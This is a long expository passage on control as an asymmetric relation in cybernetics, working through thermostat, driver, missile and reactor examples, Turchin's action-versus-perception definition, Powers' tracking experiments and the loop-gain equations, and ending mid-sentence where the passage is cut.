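# Control as an asymmetric relation between a controller and a controlled system

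## The parts of a control loop and the question of its direction

Control is a relation between two systems in which one, the controller, brings a quantity in the other, the controlled system, to a chosen value or keeps it there. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and a cruise control the speed of a car. Cybernetics is the general study of such arrangements. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, trace the name to the Greek word for a steersman and the modern field to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1948 book on control and communication in animals and machines.

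People say that the thermostat controls the room, not that the room controls the thermostat. Yet the thermostat works only because the room also acts on it, and a closed loop of influence has no starting point. Writers disagree about where the direction of control comes from. Some attribute it to the difference between acting on a thing and perceiving it, others to the steadiness of the result or the fact that one party gets what it wants, and others only to how an observer chooses to describe the loop.

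### A heated room

On a winter day when it is 5 °C outside, a thermostat set to 20 °C controls the heater in a room. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) describes how the older, mechanical kind of thermostat works. It contains a coiled strip made of two metals that expand by different amounts. As the air cools, the coil unwinds until its free end touches an electrical contact, which turns the heater on. As the air warms, the coil winds up again and its end leaves the contact, which turns the heater off. Moving the contact with a lever changes the temperature at which the coil touches it. A digital thermostat does the same job by converting the temperature into a number and calculating its difference from the set temperature.

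The *controller* is the part of the loop that people say does the controlling, here the thermostat together with the heater. The *controlled system* is the part it acts on, here the room with its air and walls. The *controlled variable* is the air temperature, the only property of the room that matters to this loop. The controller's *action* is the heat that flows from the heater into the air. The air temperature also affects the controller by bending the coil. Cyberneticians call this influence *perception*, without implying consciousness. The *goal*, or reference value, is 20 °C, which exists physically as the position of the contact. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as an open window, a cold night or an oven in the corner, is a *disturbance*.

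The boundary between controller and controlled system is partly a matter of choice. Horsman and colleagues count the heater as part of the controlled system, which engineers call the plant, and treat the thermostat alone as the controller. Heylighen and Joslyn count heating as the thermostat's own action, and they note that the parts are functions, which need not match separate pieces of hardware. The choice makes no physical difference, but it changes what counts as the controller's action. That action is a small electrical signal if the heater belongs to the plant, but enough heat to warm a room if the heater belongs to the controller. Anyone who bases the direction of control on the strength of the action therefore has to specify where the boundary is.

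### Negative and positive feedback

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives a test for whether one part of a machine affects another. The test is to change the state of the first part, leave the rest as it was, and see whether the next change in the second part differs. Warming the room from 18 °C to 22 °C makes the coil leave its contact, so the room affects the thermostat. Holding the contact shut makes the room warmer than it would otherwise be, so the thermostat also affects the room. Because each affects the other, there is feedback between them. When the effect runs only one way, as from a microphone to an amplifier, Ashby says that the first part "dominates" the second.

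This definition is broad enough to include an ordinary pendulum, whose position and momentum affect each other, and Ashby reports that practical experimenters objected to it for that reason. They wanted to reserve the word "feedback" for a return connection that one could point to, such as a wire. Theorists answered that requiring such a connection would fill the theory with irrelevant detail. Ashby himself thought the dispute mattered little. The broad usage is also common in engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, for example, defines feedback as the interaction of dynamical systems that influence each other.

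Feedback comes in two kinds, according to what happens to a departure from some resting value. Heylighen and Joslyn write the simplest case as

Δy(t + Δt) = k Δy(t),

where Δy is the deviation and k the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies it. If k is negative, an excess now produces a shortfall at the next step, and the feedback is negative. If k is positive, an excess produces a further excess, and the feedback is positive. People usually associate the first with stability and the second with runaway growth, which is right for most everyday cases, but in this equation the size of k matters too. With k = −0.5 a deviation of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and dies away. With k = −2 it becomes −2, then 4, then −8: the loop corrects in the right direction and so violently that it makes things worse. A positive k, for its part, produces a runaway only when it exceeds 1.

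The sign of a loop with several links is the product of the signs of its links. A link is positive if an increase in one quantity raises the next, and negative if it lowers the next. In the heated room, a higher temperature reduces the heating (negative) and more heating raises the temperature (positive), so the loop is negative.

Rabbits and grass give the same result. More rabbits eat more grass, which leaves less grass (minus), and less grass feeds fewer rabbits (plus). A rabbit population above its equilibrium therefore falls back, and one below it recovers. Heylighen and Joslyn add that the rabbits respond to the grass only after some weeks, and such a delay can make the population swing around the equilibrium instead of settling. The New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) points out that rabbits also belong to a positive loop, because more parents have more young, who become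 parents themselves. In a meadow, the shortage of grass limits this growth.

The rabbits and grass in the meadow form a negative feedback loop as good as the thermostat's, but nobody would call either one the controller. We could say that the rabbits control the grass or that the grass controls the rabbits, but neither sounds natural. No one chose the equilibrium number of rabbits, and no part of the meadow is related to that number as the thermostat's contact is related to 20 °C. Feedback alone is therefore not enough to identify a controller. The textbook companion distinguishes control from feedback by defining control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. This definition excludes the meadow, but it also excludes the regulation of body temperature in mammals, and it does not specify which part of an engineered loop controls the other.

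### Passive stability and active correction

A ball in a valley also returns to its place after a push, but it has no sensor or fuel, only gravity and friction. Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish a stable system like this, which returns to equilibrium without effort, from a goal-directed one, which has to intervene to hold a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium. If the heater in a room kept at 20 °C is switched off, the room drifts to 5 °C, because 20 °C is an equilibrium only while the heater keeps supplying heat.

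Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, draws the line in nearly the same place. A nail keeps a board from moving whatever forces act on it, and yet a nail is no control system, he argues, because a control system draws on a source of energy to keep its variable at the reference value. His simplest model shows what the energy can buy. Let P be the perceived quantity, R the reference value, O the controller's output and D the disturbance. Then

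P = O + D, and dO/dt = k(R − P).

The output keeps changing for as long as there is any error. In the room, let D be the temperature the air would have without heating, O the degrees that a smoothly adjustable heater adds, and R the setting, 20 °C. With D at 5, O settles at 15. If the night turns colder and D drops to 2, the air temperature P first falls to 17, and the error of 3 drives the output up until O reaches 18 and P is back at 20. The error shrinks exponentially, over a time of about 1/k. By contrast, a steady push on the ball moves it a little way up the slope, in proportion to the push, and it stays there until the push ends.

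The source of energy distinguishes active from passive systems better than this lasting error does, because some active controllers have one too. Suppose the heater adds 9 degrees for every degree the room is below its target. With 5 °C outside, the room then settles at 18.5 °C, because an error of 1.5 degrees produces the 13.5 degrees of heating needed to keep it there. Engineers call this proportional control. When they need to remove the remaining error, they add a term that accumulates it, as in Kennaway's model.

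Looking at energy is also not always enough to identify a controller. Rabbits live on the energy in grass, and their numbers do not recover passively, as a ball rolls downhill, but the meadow has no obvious controller. It has no reference value that one could change while leaving the rest of the loop alone, as one can with the lever on a thermostat. Having such a value is a matter of degree, because a goal may be spread through a system's construction rather than held in any one part.

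### Buffering, feedforward and feedback

Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish three ways to limit the effect of a disturbance, and the heated room can have all of them.

Buffering is passive. A thick wall slows the loss of heat from a room and evens out swings in its temperature, but it cannot bring the room to a new temperature. No wall can keep an unheated room warmer than the average temperature outside.

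Feedforward control responds to a disturbance before it affects the controlled variable. For example, a sensor on the outside wall could start the heater when the weather turns cold, while the room is still at 20 °C. But the system does not account for anything the sensor misses. If somebody has just lit the oven, the heater comes on even though the room is about to be too warm, and because nothing measures the room's temperature, such errors accumulate. NECSI observes that avoiding them would require measuring the sunlight through the windows and every other influence, and that it is much simpler to measure the quantity one cares about.

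Feedback does measure that quantity, and it corrects for the cold night, the oven and the open window without being able to tell them apart. But it can correct an error only after the error has appeared. This hardly matters for a room, because temperature drifts slowly and a good thermostat can respond to a tenth of a degree. When a disturbance is sudden, the correction may come too late. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a person who sees a gun pointed at them and should move without waiting to be hit.

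In pure feedforward, the direction of control is clear. The outdoor sensor affects the heater and the heater affects the room, but the room affects neither, so the regulator dominates the room in Ashby's sense. A toaster is an even clearer case, because its timer runs to the end whatever colour the bread has reached. The question of direction arises when the loop is closed, which also makes the regulation reliable.

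### Two senses of "asymmetric"

Many writers say that control is an asymmetric relation, but "asymmetric" has two meanings here. In logic, a relation R is asymmetric if, whenever A bears R to B, B does not bear R to A. Since A and B can be the same thing, this implies that nothing can bear the relation to itself. "Less than" is asymmetric among numbers, but "less than or equal to" is not, since 3 is less than or equal to itself. If control were asymmetric in this sense, no two systems could control each other, and no system could control itself.

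A relation can also be asymmetric in a looser sense, where two things influence each other in different ways. "Trades with" is a symmetric relation between a buyer and a seller, but money goes one way and goods the other. Only this looser sense fits the account in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, a 1996 page by the cybernetician Valentin Turchin and three colleagues. It states that the controller controls the controlled system and not the reverse, because the controller acts on the system while the system only forms a perception in the controller. But it also says that the relation contains a closed loop and that two systems can control each other.

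Jacobs (2013), in *Twenty open problems in quantum control*, doubts that there is such a difference in kind in the physics. His example is the Watt governor, a device on a steam engine whose metal ball swings outward as the engine speeds up and so reduces the steam supply. The equations for the engine contain the state of the governor, and those for the governor contain the state of the engine. He concludes that the relation is symmetric and that nothing in it marks one influence as information and the other as a response, though he still calls the governor the control device. The argument is sound against one-way influence but weaker against the looser asymmetry, because two equations can each contain the other's variable and still have quite different forms.

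Diagrams of the control loop do not settle which part is the controller. Heylighen and Joslyn note that theirs looks the same after a half turn, which swaps the controller with the environment and the goal with the disturbance. In a thermostat's loop, the outside air's 5 °C would take the place of the 20 °C set on the dial. They hold that something else built into the loop must distinguish the controller. Horsman and colleagues also reverse the usual picture, describing the plant as the user of the controller. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville held that one may as well say the room controls the thermostat, since the room's changing temperature switches the thermostat, just as the thermostat switches the heater.

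## Control as action in one direction and perception in the other

If the diagram of a control loop looks the same after a half turn, one part must be the controller because of what the parts are or how they influence each other. The Principia Cybernetica Project, edited by Turchin, Heylighen and Joslyn, looked for the difference mainly in the influences. The project set out to build a philosophical system from cybernetic concepts. Its definition of control went through three versions in five years, and only the last distinguished acting from perceiving.

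### Three definitions in five years

Turchin (1991), in *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands*, divides messages into statements, which are descriptive, and commands, which are imperative. A system C controls a system S if C receives statements from S and sends commands to it. An officer who reads reports from the front and sends back orders fits this definition exactly. A thermostat fits less well, because one can read the closing of its contact as the statement "it is below 20 °C" or as the command "heat".

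Turchin saw that describing control as commands was too narrow, since many controllers change things without sending a message. In one of his examples, the controller C is a person driving a car, and the controlled system S is the driver's surroundings, including the car and the road. The driver sees and hears what is going on and changes the position of the wheels, which directly alters the state of S. But one can also treat the steering wheel as a channel that carries the driver's commands to the road wheels.

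The boundary can also move the other way. Someone who guides a missile by remote control receives readings from its sensors and sends commands back. If the communication link counts as part of the missile, the operator changes the state of the controlled system as soon as they touch the controls, so the command becomes a direct intervention. Turchin thinks this division is unreasonable, but nothing rules it out.

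Moving the boundary changes nothing physical here either, so the difference between commanding and intervening cannot make the driver a controller. The boundary can also be moved on the return path, which Turchin does not discuss. A sensor reading on the operator's screen is a statement if the screen belongs to the link, but if the screen belongs to the operator's station, the missile has directly changed its controller's state. A definition in terms of messages therefore does little to settle the direction of control.

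The next version of the definition dropped messages. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, reports that Turchin offered it in 1992 as a preliminary and deliberately general definition. A controller controls an object if the controller's actions constrain the object's freedom. "Freedom" means only that the object could be in more than one state, and a constraint reduces the number of possible states. For example, the air in an unheated room might range from 0 to 15 °C over a winter month, but with a thermostat it might stay between 19 and 21 °C. More than one state can remain, since Joslyn counts a partial reduction as partial control.

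Constraint is easier to measure than command, but it also exists where there is no control. Friction and the slope constrain the ball in its valley, and Joslyn points out that if this kind of stability were enough for control, every stable form in the universe would be a result of control. Constraint also runs both ways. When the air is at 22 °C, the thermostat's contact cannot close, so the room reduces the thermostat's freedom just as the thermostat reduces the room's. Joslyn (1992), in *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition*, wrote that the parts of a system constrain the whole while the whole constrains the parts.

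In *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition* (1995), Turchin still describes the links of the loop as restrictions of freedom, but he divides the controller into two parts, and this division creates the asymmetry. A year later, Turchin, Heylighen, Joslyn and Bollen published the resulting definition on Principia Cybernetica Web without referring to freedom. The controller may change the state of the controlled system "in any way", even by destroying it, and the controlled system acts on the controller by forming a perception in it. *Other Definitions of Control* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1996) describes rival definitions, including the one in terms of statements and commands, as either equivalent to this one or special cases of it. The 1991 version is better described as a special case, which is what Turchin himself had called it.

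### The representation as a filter

In the 1996 account the controller contains a *representation* of the controlled system and an *agent*, which is the part responsible for the controller's actions. The driver shows how they work together:

1. The agent turns the steering wheel, which changes the angle of the front wheels.
2. The car's own dynamics turn that angle into a new position on the road, and disturbances such as a gust of wind alter the result.
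3. The driver's eyes pick up the new position, which changes the representation, in this case the driver's impression of where the car is.
4. The agent responds to the changed representation by turning the steering wheel again. If there is a goal, such as the middle of the lane, the agent compares the representation with it and acts to reduce the difference.

The controller affects one variable directly, the wheel angle, and observes another, the position in the lane. Only the dynamics of the controlled system connect the two.

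The argument for asymmetry depends on the third step. The only thing the road changes in the driver is the driver's representation. The road can therefore affect the driver's actions only through that representation, and only as much as the changes in it allow. In the dialogue, Turchin compares the representation to a transducer, or filter.

Turchin writes M for the procedure that turns a state of the world W into a representation R, so that M(W) = R. The agent chooses its action a by a rule f, so that a = f(R). If two states of the world give the same representation, M(W₁) = M(W₂), the agent does the same thing in both. For a fixed rule, the controlled system can therefore never cause the agent to take more different actions than the representation has states. The mechanical thermostat's representation has two states, because the coil either touches the contact or does not. The thermostat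 does the same thing whether the room is at 5 °C or at 19 °C, dark or sunlit, empty or full of people.

Turchin illustrates the asymmetry with a computer. The machine changes its data directly, but the data affect the machine only when it reaches a conditional instruction, such as one to take a certain step if x is less than y. At that moment, the machine's representation of the data is a single truth value, which can only select one of a few paths that the program already contains.

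The filter also gives a reason to exclude the meadow of rabbits and grass, which feedback alone could not exclude. A rabbit perceives grass and acts on it by eating it, but the loop that regulates the number of rabbits runs through their food. The grass they eat becomes more rabbits, so it changes the population itself, not a representation of the grass inside the population.

### Control as the unit of metasystem transitions

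This definition is deliberately broad and, in its basic form, requires neither a stable result nor a goal. Principia Cybernetica Web says that nature and people build complicated cybernetic systems out of this unit, and accepts that the definition includes some systems that most other writers would not call control.

Their reason was a theory of evolution that Turchin introduced in his book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transition Theory* describes control as the basic mode of organisation in complex systems. It reconstructs all of history since the Big Bang as a sequence of *metasystem transitions*, the events in which new levels of control arise.

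Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition* explains what happens in one. A system S exists in a number of copies, perhaps with variations. The copies become parts of a larger system S′, which also has a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. One can also describe the change by what each level does. If A is the activity of the highest level before the transition, and A′ is the activity of the new level above it, then

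control of A = A′.

In a mechanical calculator, for example, the highest level carries out the four operations of arithmetic. A computer with a stored program adds a level, because the program controls which operations the hardware executes. Fortran added another, a translator that produces the program from what the user writes. In the history of animals, movement is the control of position, and the simple reflex is the control of movement. Complex reflexes, learned associations, human thinking and culture follow, each controlling the one before it.

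This theory's definition of control has to cover cells in a body and conscripts in an army as well as machines. The first many-celled organisms are a hard case because their control mechanism did little more than hold the cells together, and no separate part of the organism did the holding. They had nothing an engineer would recognize as a sensor or a reference value. The definition therefore allows any component of the scheme to shrink to nothing, and *Special Cases of Control* (Turchin and Heylighen, 1996) accepts blind control, the harmonic oscillator and the relation of a metalanguage to a language as limiting cases.

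The theory needs a concept of control that is asymmetric as well as broad. If the cells of a body controlled its nervous system in the same sense that it controls them, neither would be the higher level. This may be why Principia Cybernetica built the asymmetry into its scheme from the start. Its *Powers' Definition of Control* compares the scheme with that of the control theorist William Powers, in which the asymmetry follows from one variable being much larger than another, and concedes that in the project's own scheme the asymmetry is "automatically assumed".

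Assuming in a definition that control has a direction is not evidence that a particular loop has one. Anyone who applies the scheme to a heated room still has to show that the room influences the thermostat through a representation and that the thermostat does not influence the room through something similar.

### How much a filtered influence can do

The filter limits the number of different responses the controlled system can trigger, but not their size. When the coil in a thermostat moves a fraction of a millimetre, it switches on several kilowatts of heat. A smoke detector may have only two states, but a change from one to the other can empty a building. In Turchin's computer, the data can only select one of the program's paths, but one of those paths might erase everything in memory. The stored-program design that he counts as a metasystem transition also treats programs as data, so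 changing the data can change the instructions.

The defence is that the controlled system does not determine what a change in the representation leads to. Joslyn's example is a simple organism that lives in the sea, where warm water lies above cold. It can be too hot, too cold or just right, and it can swim up, swim down or do nothing, so there are 3³ = 27 possible rules linking its perceptions to its actions. Only three keep it at the right temperature. All three send it down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold, and they differ in what it does when the temperature is right. Joslyn writes that any other rule produces a runaway, but this is too strong, since an organism that never moved would merely fail to correct its temperature.

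The water can make the organism too hot, but the organism swims down in response because of how it is built. That rule came from natural selection, just as a thermostat's rule comes from an engineer. Joslyn calculates that narrowing 27 rules to three takes log₂(27/3), or about 3.17, bits of information. He distinguishes rules, which could have been otherwise, from laws of nature, which could not, and argues that in a control system the link from perception to action has to be a rule. This answers the objection about small changes fairly well, because although the cold air triggers the heater, the designer decided that it would trigger a heater and not a fan.

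The example also shows that the definition does not require success. All 27 organisms perceive and act, so on the basic scheme they all stand in the same relation to the water, including those that swim towards the heat when they are already too hot.

A harder problem is that one can control a system by changing only its representations. Someone who wants the heating on can hold an ice pack against the thermostat. That person controls the heater by changing only the thermostat's representation of the air temperature.

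Turchin's missile example raises the same problem without any trickery. The operator's commands reach the missile through its receiver, and the missile steers according to what the receiver registers. The operator and the missile therefore each influence the other through a filter, yet the operator is the controller. Principia Cybernetica Web infers that the controlled system does not control the controller from the premise that it changes only the representation, but the missile example shows that this does not follow.

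The inference needs another premise, and the most natural one is that the controlled system has no representation and goal of its own guiding its influence on the controller. The cold air meets this condition, but the person with the ice pack does not, because they are trying to turn the heater on and will keep the pack there until it comes on.

### What "in any way" can mean

The operator can change the missile's state only through the commands its designers provided for. Other controllers are limited in the same way because they act through actuators, which are as selective as sensors. A mechanical thermostat distinguishes two states of the room and can do only two things, heat the room or leave it alone. Joslyn's organism has three perceptions and three actions. If distinguishing only two or three states makes perception narrow, then action is just as narrow in these examples.

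Jacobs's argument about the Watt governor is stronger here than it was against the general idea of asymmetry, because the governor senses only one quantity in the engine and changes only one.

As a claim about power, then, "in any way" is false of nearly every controller. The dialogue suggests a weaker reading. Turchin writes there that the controller's effect may be of any kind and degree, but also that agents can be stronger or weaker, that an agent may be so weak that it practically does not exist, and that diagrams of control leave out such differences. On this reading, the definition allows any action by the controller, strong or weak, a push or a signal, but requires the influence that comes back to arrive through a representation.

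On this reading, the definition is true of ordinary controllers, but the controller's reach does not help determine the direction of control. The thermostat is the controller because nothing in the room reads the air temperature and acts on the thermostat by a rule. The heater's limited power does not matter. When both paths run through a representation, as they do between the operator and the missile, each party qualifies as the controller, and we have to look at their goals to decide between them.

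### The exploding reactor

Suppose operators in a control room next to a chemical reactor watch its temperature and pressure on dials and adjust its cooling. One day the reactor explodes and destroys the control room. The explosion affects the controller far more than any change in the dials could, and the effect does not pass through the dials. The reactor has acted on its controller directly, as the definition allows the controller to act on the reactor.

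Less dramatic cases are common. A crash injures the driver, though the road was supposed to affect the driver only through the eyes and ears. Over the years, sparks burn away the surface of a thermostat's contact and change the temperature at which it switches. In each of these cases, the controlled system directly changes the agent or the goal.

In the dialogue, Turchin describes two men fighting, each of whom affects the other by being seen and by landing blows. He treats the fight as mutual control. Unlike the fighters, the reactor does not perceive the control room, so its explosion cannot be control in the full sense. But the project also recognises control without perception, and Turchin suggests in the same dialogue that cosmic rays control genes in this way when they cause mutations. By that standard the exploding reactor controls the control room, which hardly anyone would want to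 say. This case is difficult to exclude because the theory of metasystem transitions needed a broad concept of control.

The best reply relies on the opening words of the 1996 definition, which describe control as the "operation mode" of a system. A system can be in such a mode at one time and not at another. While the dials work and the walls stand, the reactor affects the operators only through what they read. The explosion ends that mode rather than acting within it, so it does not show that the reactor had been controlling the operators all along.

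Consistency requires treating the controller's power to destroy the controlled system in the same way. Once the operator has blown up the missile, there is nothing left to perceive or steer. Destruction therefore ends the relation whichever side causes it, so the power to destroy cannot distinguish the controller from the controlled system. Turchin comes close to this when he remarks that complete destruction is not the most interesting case.

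This reply saves the definition by making it conditional. As long as the controlled system affects the controller only through the representation, its influence stays within what the representation allows. That is close to a tautology, but whether the condition holds in a given case is a factual question, which one can answer by listing the paths through which the controlled system affects the controller. The condition holds better for the operator of a distant missile than for a driver inside a car. Engineers go to some expense to make it hold, for example by putting thick walls between a reactor and its control room. In such cases, the asymmetry between action and perception is a result of the construction and would end if the walls failed.

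## Control as keeping a variable steady against disturbance

Under Turchin's basic scheme, even those of Joslyn's organisms that swim towards the heat are controllers. Powers uses a stricter definition in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers from 1960 to 1988. For him and the psychologist Richard Marken, who wrote the foreword, a system controls a quantity only if it succeeds in holding it near a chosen value while other influences keep pushing it away.

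### Steady results from varying actions

Powers starts from William James's observation that organisms reach the same ends by different means. For example, crosswinds, bumps, tilts in the road and soft tyres can all disturb a car's path, but over a hundred miles it strays from its course by no more than a foot or two. The driver achieves this by constantly moving the steering wheel, and has no preference about the wheel's position. If the driver held the wheel still, the car would soon go off the road.

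Control is observed in the stability of the variable rather than in the controller's actions. A furnace turns on and off irregularly, depending on the weather, while the temperature near the thermostat stays at 68 °F (20 °C) by day and 62 °F (about 17 °C) by night. Marken, in a 1988 paper quoted by Joslyn, defines a controlled event as a physical variable that remains stable despite factors that should make it vary. The variable may also be a function of several others, as the distance between two cars is a function of their positions.

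Powers holds that, strictly speaking, a control system keeps its perception of a variable steady. For example, a thermostat next to a draughty window keeps its own coil at 20 °C while the far end of the room reaches 23 °C. Engineers tend to call the room temperature the system's output because the user cares about it, and they protect the sensor from every other influence. Animals have no such user, and the effects of their behaviour matter to them only through what reaches their own inputs.

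Marken's definition, unlike Turchin's, concerns a single variable rather than the whole controlled system. It also identifies a controlled variable without identifying a controller. Joslyn notes that the definition applies whether an organism, a machine or some other physical process keeps the variable steady.

### Stability without control

Joslyn separates two senses of control. The first is constraint, as in Turchin's 1992 definition, and even a valley constrains a ball in this sense. When the surroundings change, the limits they set on the system would ordinarily change too. The second sense, real control, also requires something inside the system to cancel that change, though Joslyn adds that the same parts can be grouped in other ways. If the valley changes shape or gravity grows stronger, an ordinary ball rolls to the new lowest point. If the ball instead stayed where it was, partway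 up the slope, something would be controlling its position.

A system can be constantly active, unlike a ball at rest, and still not meet this condition. A pan of water boils at a steady rate over a steady flame, and a spinning top keeps a steady axis on a level table. But turning up the flame makes the water boil faster, and Joslyn says tilting the table shifts the top, so he counts neither as controlled.

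The pan of boiling water is a harder case than Marken suggests, because he considers only the rate of boiling. The water's temperature stays at about 100 °C whether the flame is high or low, though more heat should raise it. The extra heat turns water into steam, which carries the heat away. A pressure cooker even changes the temperature at which the water settles. By Marken's definition, the temperature of boiling water looks like a controlled variable.

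"Should" has to refer to what would happen without the process that opposes the disturbance, not to what an informed observer would expect. An engineer who knows about thermostats would not expect a heated room to get colder, just as a physicist would not expect boiling water to get hotter. The pan therefore qualifies, since the water would get hotter if no steam carried heat away. A more promising difference is that a heater opposes the cold with fuel of its own, whereas the steam carries off only the heat that the flame supplied.

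Joslyn also rules out two trivial kinds of steadiness. In the first, the disturbance never reaches the variable. For example, the weather does not affect the number of chairs in a room. Similarly, a gyroscope in good gimbals keeps its axis pointing the same way when its stand tilts, mainly because the gimbals transmit hardly any turning force. In the second, the variable cannot change, as when someone bolts a ball to a pedestal.

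From the outside, these cases can look exactly like control. Powers, who repaired gun-pointing systems in the Second World War, describes pushing down on a gun barrel that a motor holds in position. The barrel feels set in concrete, but it has moved, too little to see or feel, and the motor has pushed back. If someone switches off the power, the barrel drops to the deck.

### Testing for a controlled variable

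Finding out whether a variable is under control takes an experiment. Powers called his method the test for the controlled variable. The observer guesses which variable is under control, predicts how far an unopposed disturbance would move it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about that far, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, the observer looks for the action that cancelled the disturbance and checks whether the cancelling stops when the suspected controller can no longer sense the variable.

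Opening a window in a heated room might lower the temperature by 10 degrees if nothing opposed it. Suppose it falls by only a tenth of a degree. The observer finds that the heater is working harder, then wraps the thermostat in insulation and sees the room grow cold. The last step is what points to a controller, but only if the observer already knows which link in the loop is the perception, because cutting the loop anywhere would have let the room cool. The observer cannot learn which link that is from the steady temperature alone.

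In a 1978 paper, Powers described a simple tracking task that shows the same pattern in people. The subject sits at a screen and holds a stick that pivots near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moves up and down in front of a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer sets the cursor's position by adding the angle of the stick to a slowly changing random number. The subject can see the cursor but cannot see the random number. In the basic version, the subject tries to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots for 60 seconds.

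Powers used regular waves as the disturbance until a critic suggested that the subjects were memorizing them. He then switched to random numbers, in a sequence that took 37,000 hours to repeat.

If nobody touched the stick, the cursor would copy the random number exactly. Practised subjects, who never saw the disturbance, kept the cursor's root-mean-square error to about 2% of full scale, and the stick's movement mirrored the disturbance to within the same margin. If the disturbance had a standard deviation of 20% of full scale and the errors were unrelated to it, the stick and the disturbance would correlate at about −0.995.

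The cursor, which the subject did see, can have almost no correlation with the stick. Kennaway named his paper after this effect. In his model, the error determines how fast the action changes, and a quantity that stays within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change over a long run. Powers's data suggested that his subjects worked roughly this way. The simulation that best fitted the data had a negative loop gain with a magnitude of at least 30.

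Two variations show that the subjects set the goal and that it concerned the cursor, not the stick. When Powers asked subjects to hold the cursor at another position of their choice, they did so just as well. When he asked them to move the cursor in a slow rhythm, the stick and the cursor moved alike until the disturbance began. After that, the cursor kept its rhythm while the stick moved irregularly.

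The results are good evidence that people can form a loop of this kind. They are weaker evidence for Marken's larger claim that all behaviour is control, because the participants were practised and were doing a simple task on request. The results also leave little doubt that the person was the controller, but mainly because everyone already knew that the person was watching the screen.

### The loop in two equations

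Powers and Heylighen both tried to find the direction of control in the equations of the loop. With signs that suit a heater, these are

a = K(r − p)

p = E(d + a).

Here r is the goal, p the perception, a the action and d the disturbance. K is the amount of action per unit of error, and E is the amount by which a unit of action or disturbance changes the perception. Putting the first equation into the second gives p = Ed + KEr − KEp, and collecting the terms in p gives

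p = (KEr + Ed)/(1 + KE).

Putting the second into the first gives

a = K(r − Ed)/(1 + KE).

In the heated room, let d be the temperature the air would have without heating and a the number of degrees the heater adds, so that E = 1. Let the goal r be 20 °C and K be 100. When d is −5, the room settles at 19.75 °C and the heater adds 24.75 degrees. When d falls to −15, the room settles at 19.65 °C and the heater adds 34.65 degrees. The ten-degree drop in d therefore lowers the room's temperature by only a tenth of a degree.

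As in the earlier example of proportional control, a small error remains. A more sensitive controller reduces this error while acting only slightly more. With d at −5, doubling K to 200 cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.12 degrees and raises the heating only from 24.75 to 24.88.

Each trip round this loop multiplies a change by −KE, or −100. In Heylighen and Joslyn's step-by-step equation, even a factor of −2 produced growing swings. The same would happen here if the heater made its whole correction at once. In an unheated room at −5 °C, the error is 25 degrees, so the heater would add 2,500 degrees, and the next correction would be to remove almost 250,000.

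Real heaters and muscles take time to respond, so Powers lets the output move only a fraction of the way to its computed value at each step. The best fraction is 1/(1 + KE), here 1/101, which takes the heating from zero to 24.75 degrees in a single step. At fractions of 2/101 or more, the heating swings back and forth without settling. A loop can therefore have a very high gain and still be stable if it responds slowly enough.

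Heylighen's 1996 page for Principia Cybernetica prints the second equation as p = E(d − a). Together with a = K(r − p), this makes the feedback positive, because a room that is too cold increases a, and a larger a makes the room colder still. The page's two solutions do not match each other either. They are

a = KE(r/E − d)/(KE + 1)

p = KE(r − d/K)/(KE − 1).

The first belongs to the loop with a plus sign and the second to the loop with a minus sign. With the numbers above for a day at −5 °C, they give 24.75 degrees of heating in a room at 20.25 °C. But in the page's first equation, a room at 20.25 °C would make a equal to −25.25.

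The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty formula for p also approaches r as KE grows. But the equilibrium it describes is unstable, since each trip round the loop makes any departure a hundred times larger. Powers warns that the algebra gives spurious answers when a positive loop gain reaches 1. Correcting the page requires changing the sign in its second equation and replacing its solution for p with the one derived above. The argument about asymmetry does not depend on the mistake.

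### The sizes of K and E

Apart from the signs, the two equations keep the same form when r and a are swapped with d and p. Heylighen concluded in Principia Cybernetica that the asymmetry must come from the sizes of the constants. If K is much larger than E, the perception stays close to the goal whatever the disturbance. If E is large, even the smallest disturbance drives the perception away from the goal, which he describes as poor control or none.

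Powers had made nearly the same argument in a two-page 1988 note, *The Asymmetry of Control*. He drew the organism and its environment as two triangles, each of which receives the other's output and one input from elsewhere. K and E measure how strongly the organism and the environment, respectively, respond to their inputs. If both were very large, each side would control the other's output and the relation would be symmetric. But organisms are highly sensitive to their inputs, while environments usually pass on less than they receive, so E is around 1 or smaller. Organisms therefore control their environments, and not the reverse.

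However, K and E depend on the units. Suppose we measure the heating and the outdoor cold in units of ten degrees but still measure the room's temperature in single degrees. The disturbance of −5 becomes −0.5 and the heating of 24.75 becomes 2.475. K falls to 10, because each degree of error now produces 10 of the new units of heating, and E rises to 10, because each new unit changes the room's temperature by 10 degrees. K and E are now equal, so the asymmetry is gone by Heylighen's criterion, even though the room is still at 19.75 °C.

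In units of a hundred degrees, K is 1 and E is 100, which should mean poor control, but again the room has not changed. The criterion also fails in the other direction. If K is 1 and E is 0.001, K is a thousand times larger than E. In units of a thousandth of a degree, these values describe a heater that adds a thousandth of a degree for each degree of error. With −5 °C outside, it would warm the room by about a fortieth of a degree.

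K and E could be compared in the heating example by using degrees for both the heating and the result, but most loops have no such common unit. When a driver steers, the action is the angle of the wheel and the perception is a position in the lane, so K is an angle per metre and E is metres per unit of angle. Because these units differ, neither K nor E can be called larger.

A better defence is to measure each variable as a fraction of its range, as Powers does when he compares a physical variable with the sensor signal that represents it. If the heater can add up to 40 degrees and the thermostat's sensor covers 40 degrees, K is 100 and E is 1 in any units. But the comparison then depends on how much of the sensor's range the room's temperature never reaches. A sensor that covered only 19.5 to 20.5 °C would control the room just as well in both kinds of weather, but K would be 2.5 and E would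 be 40.

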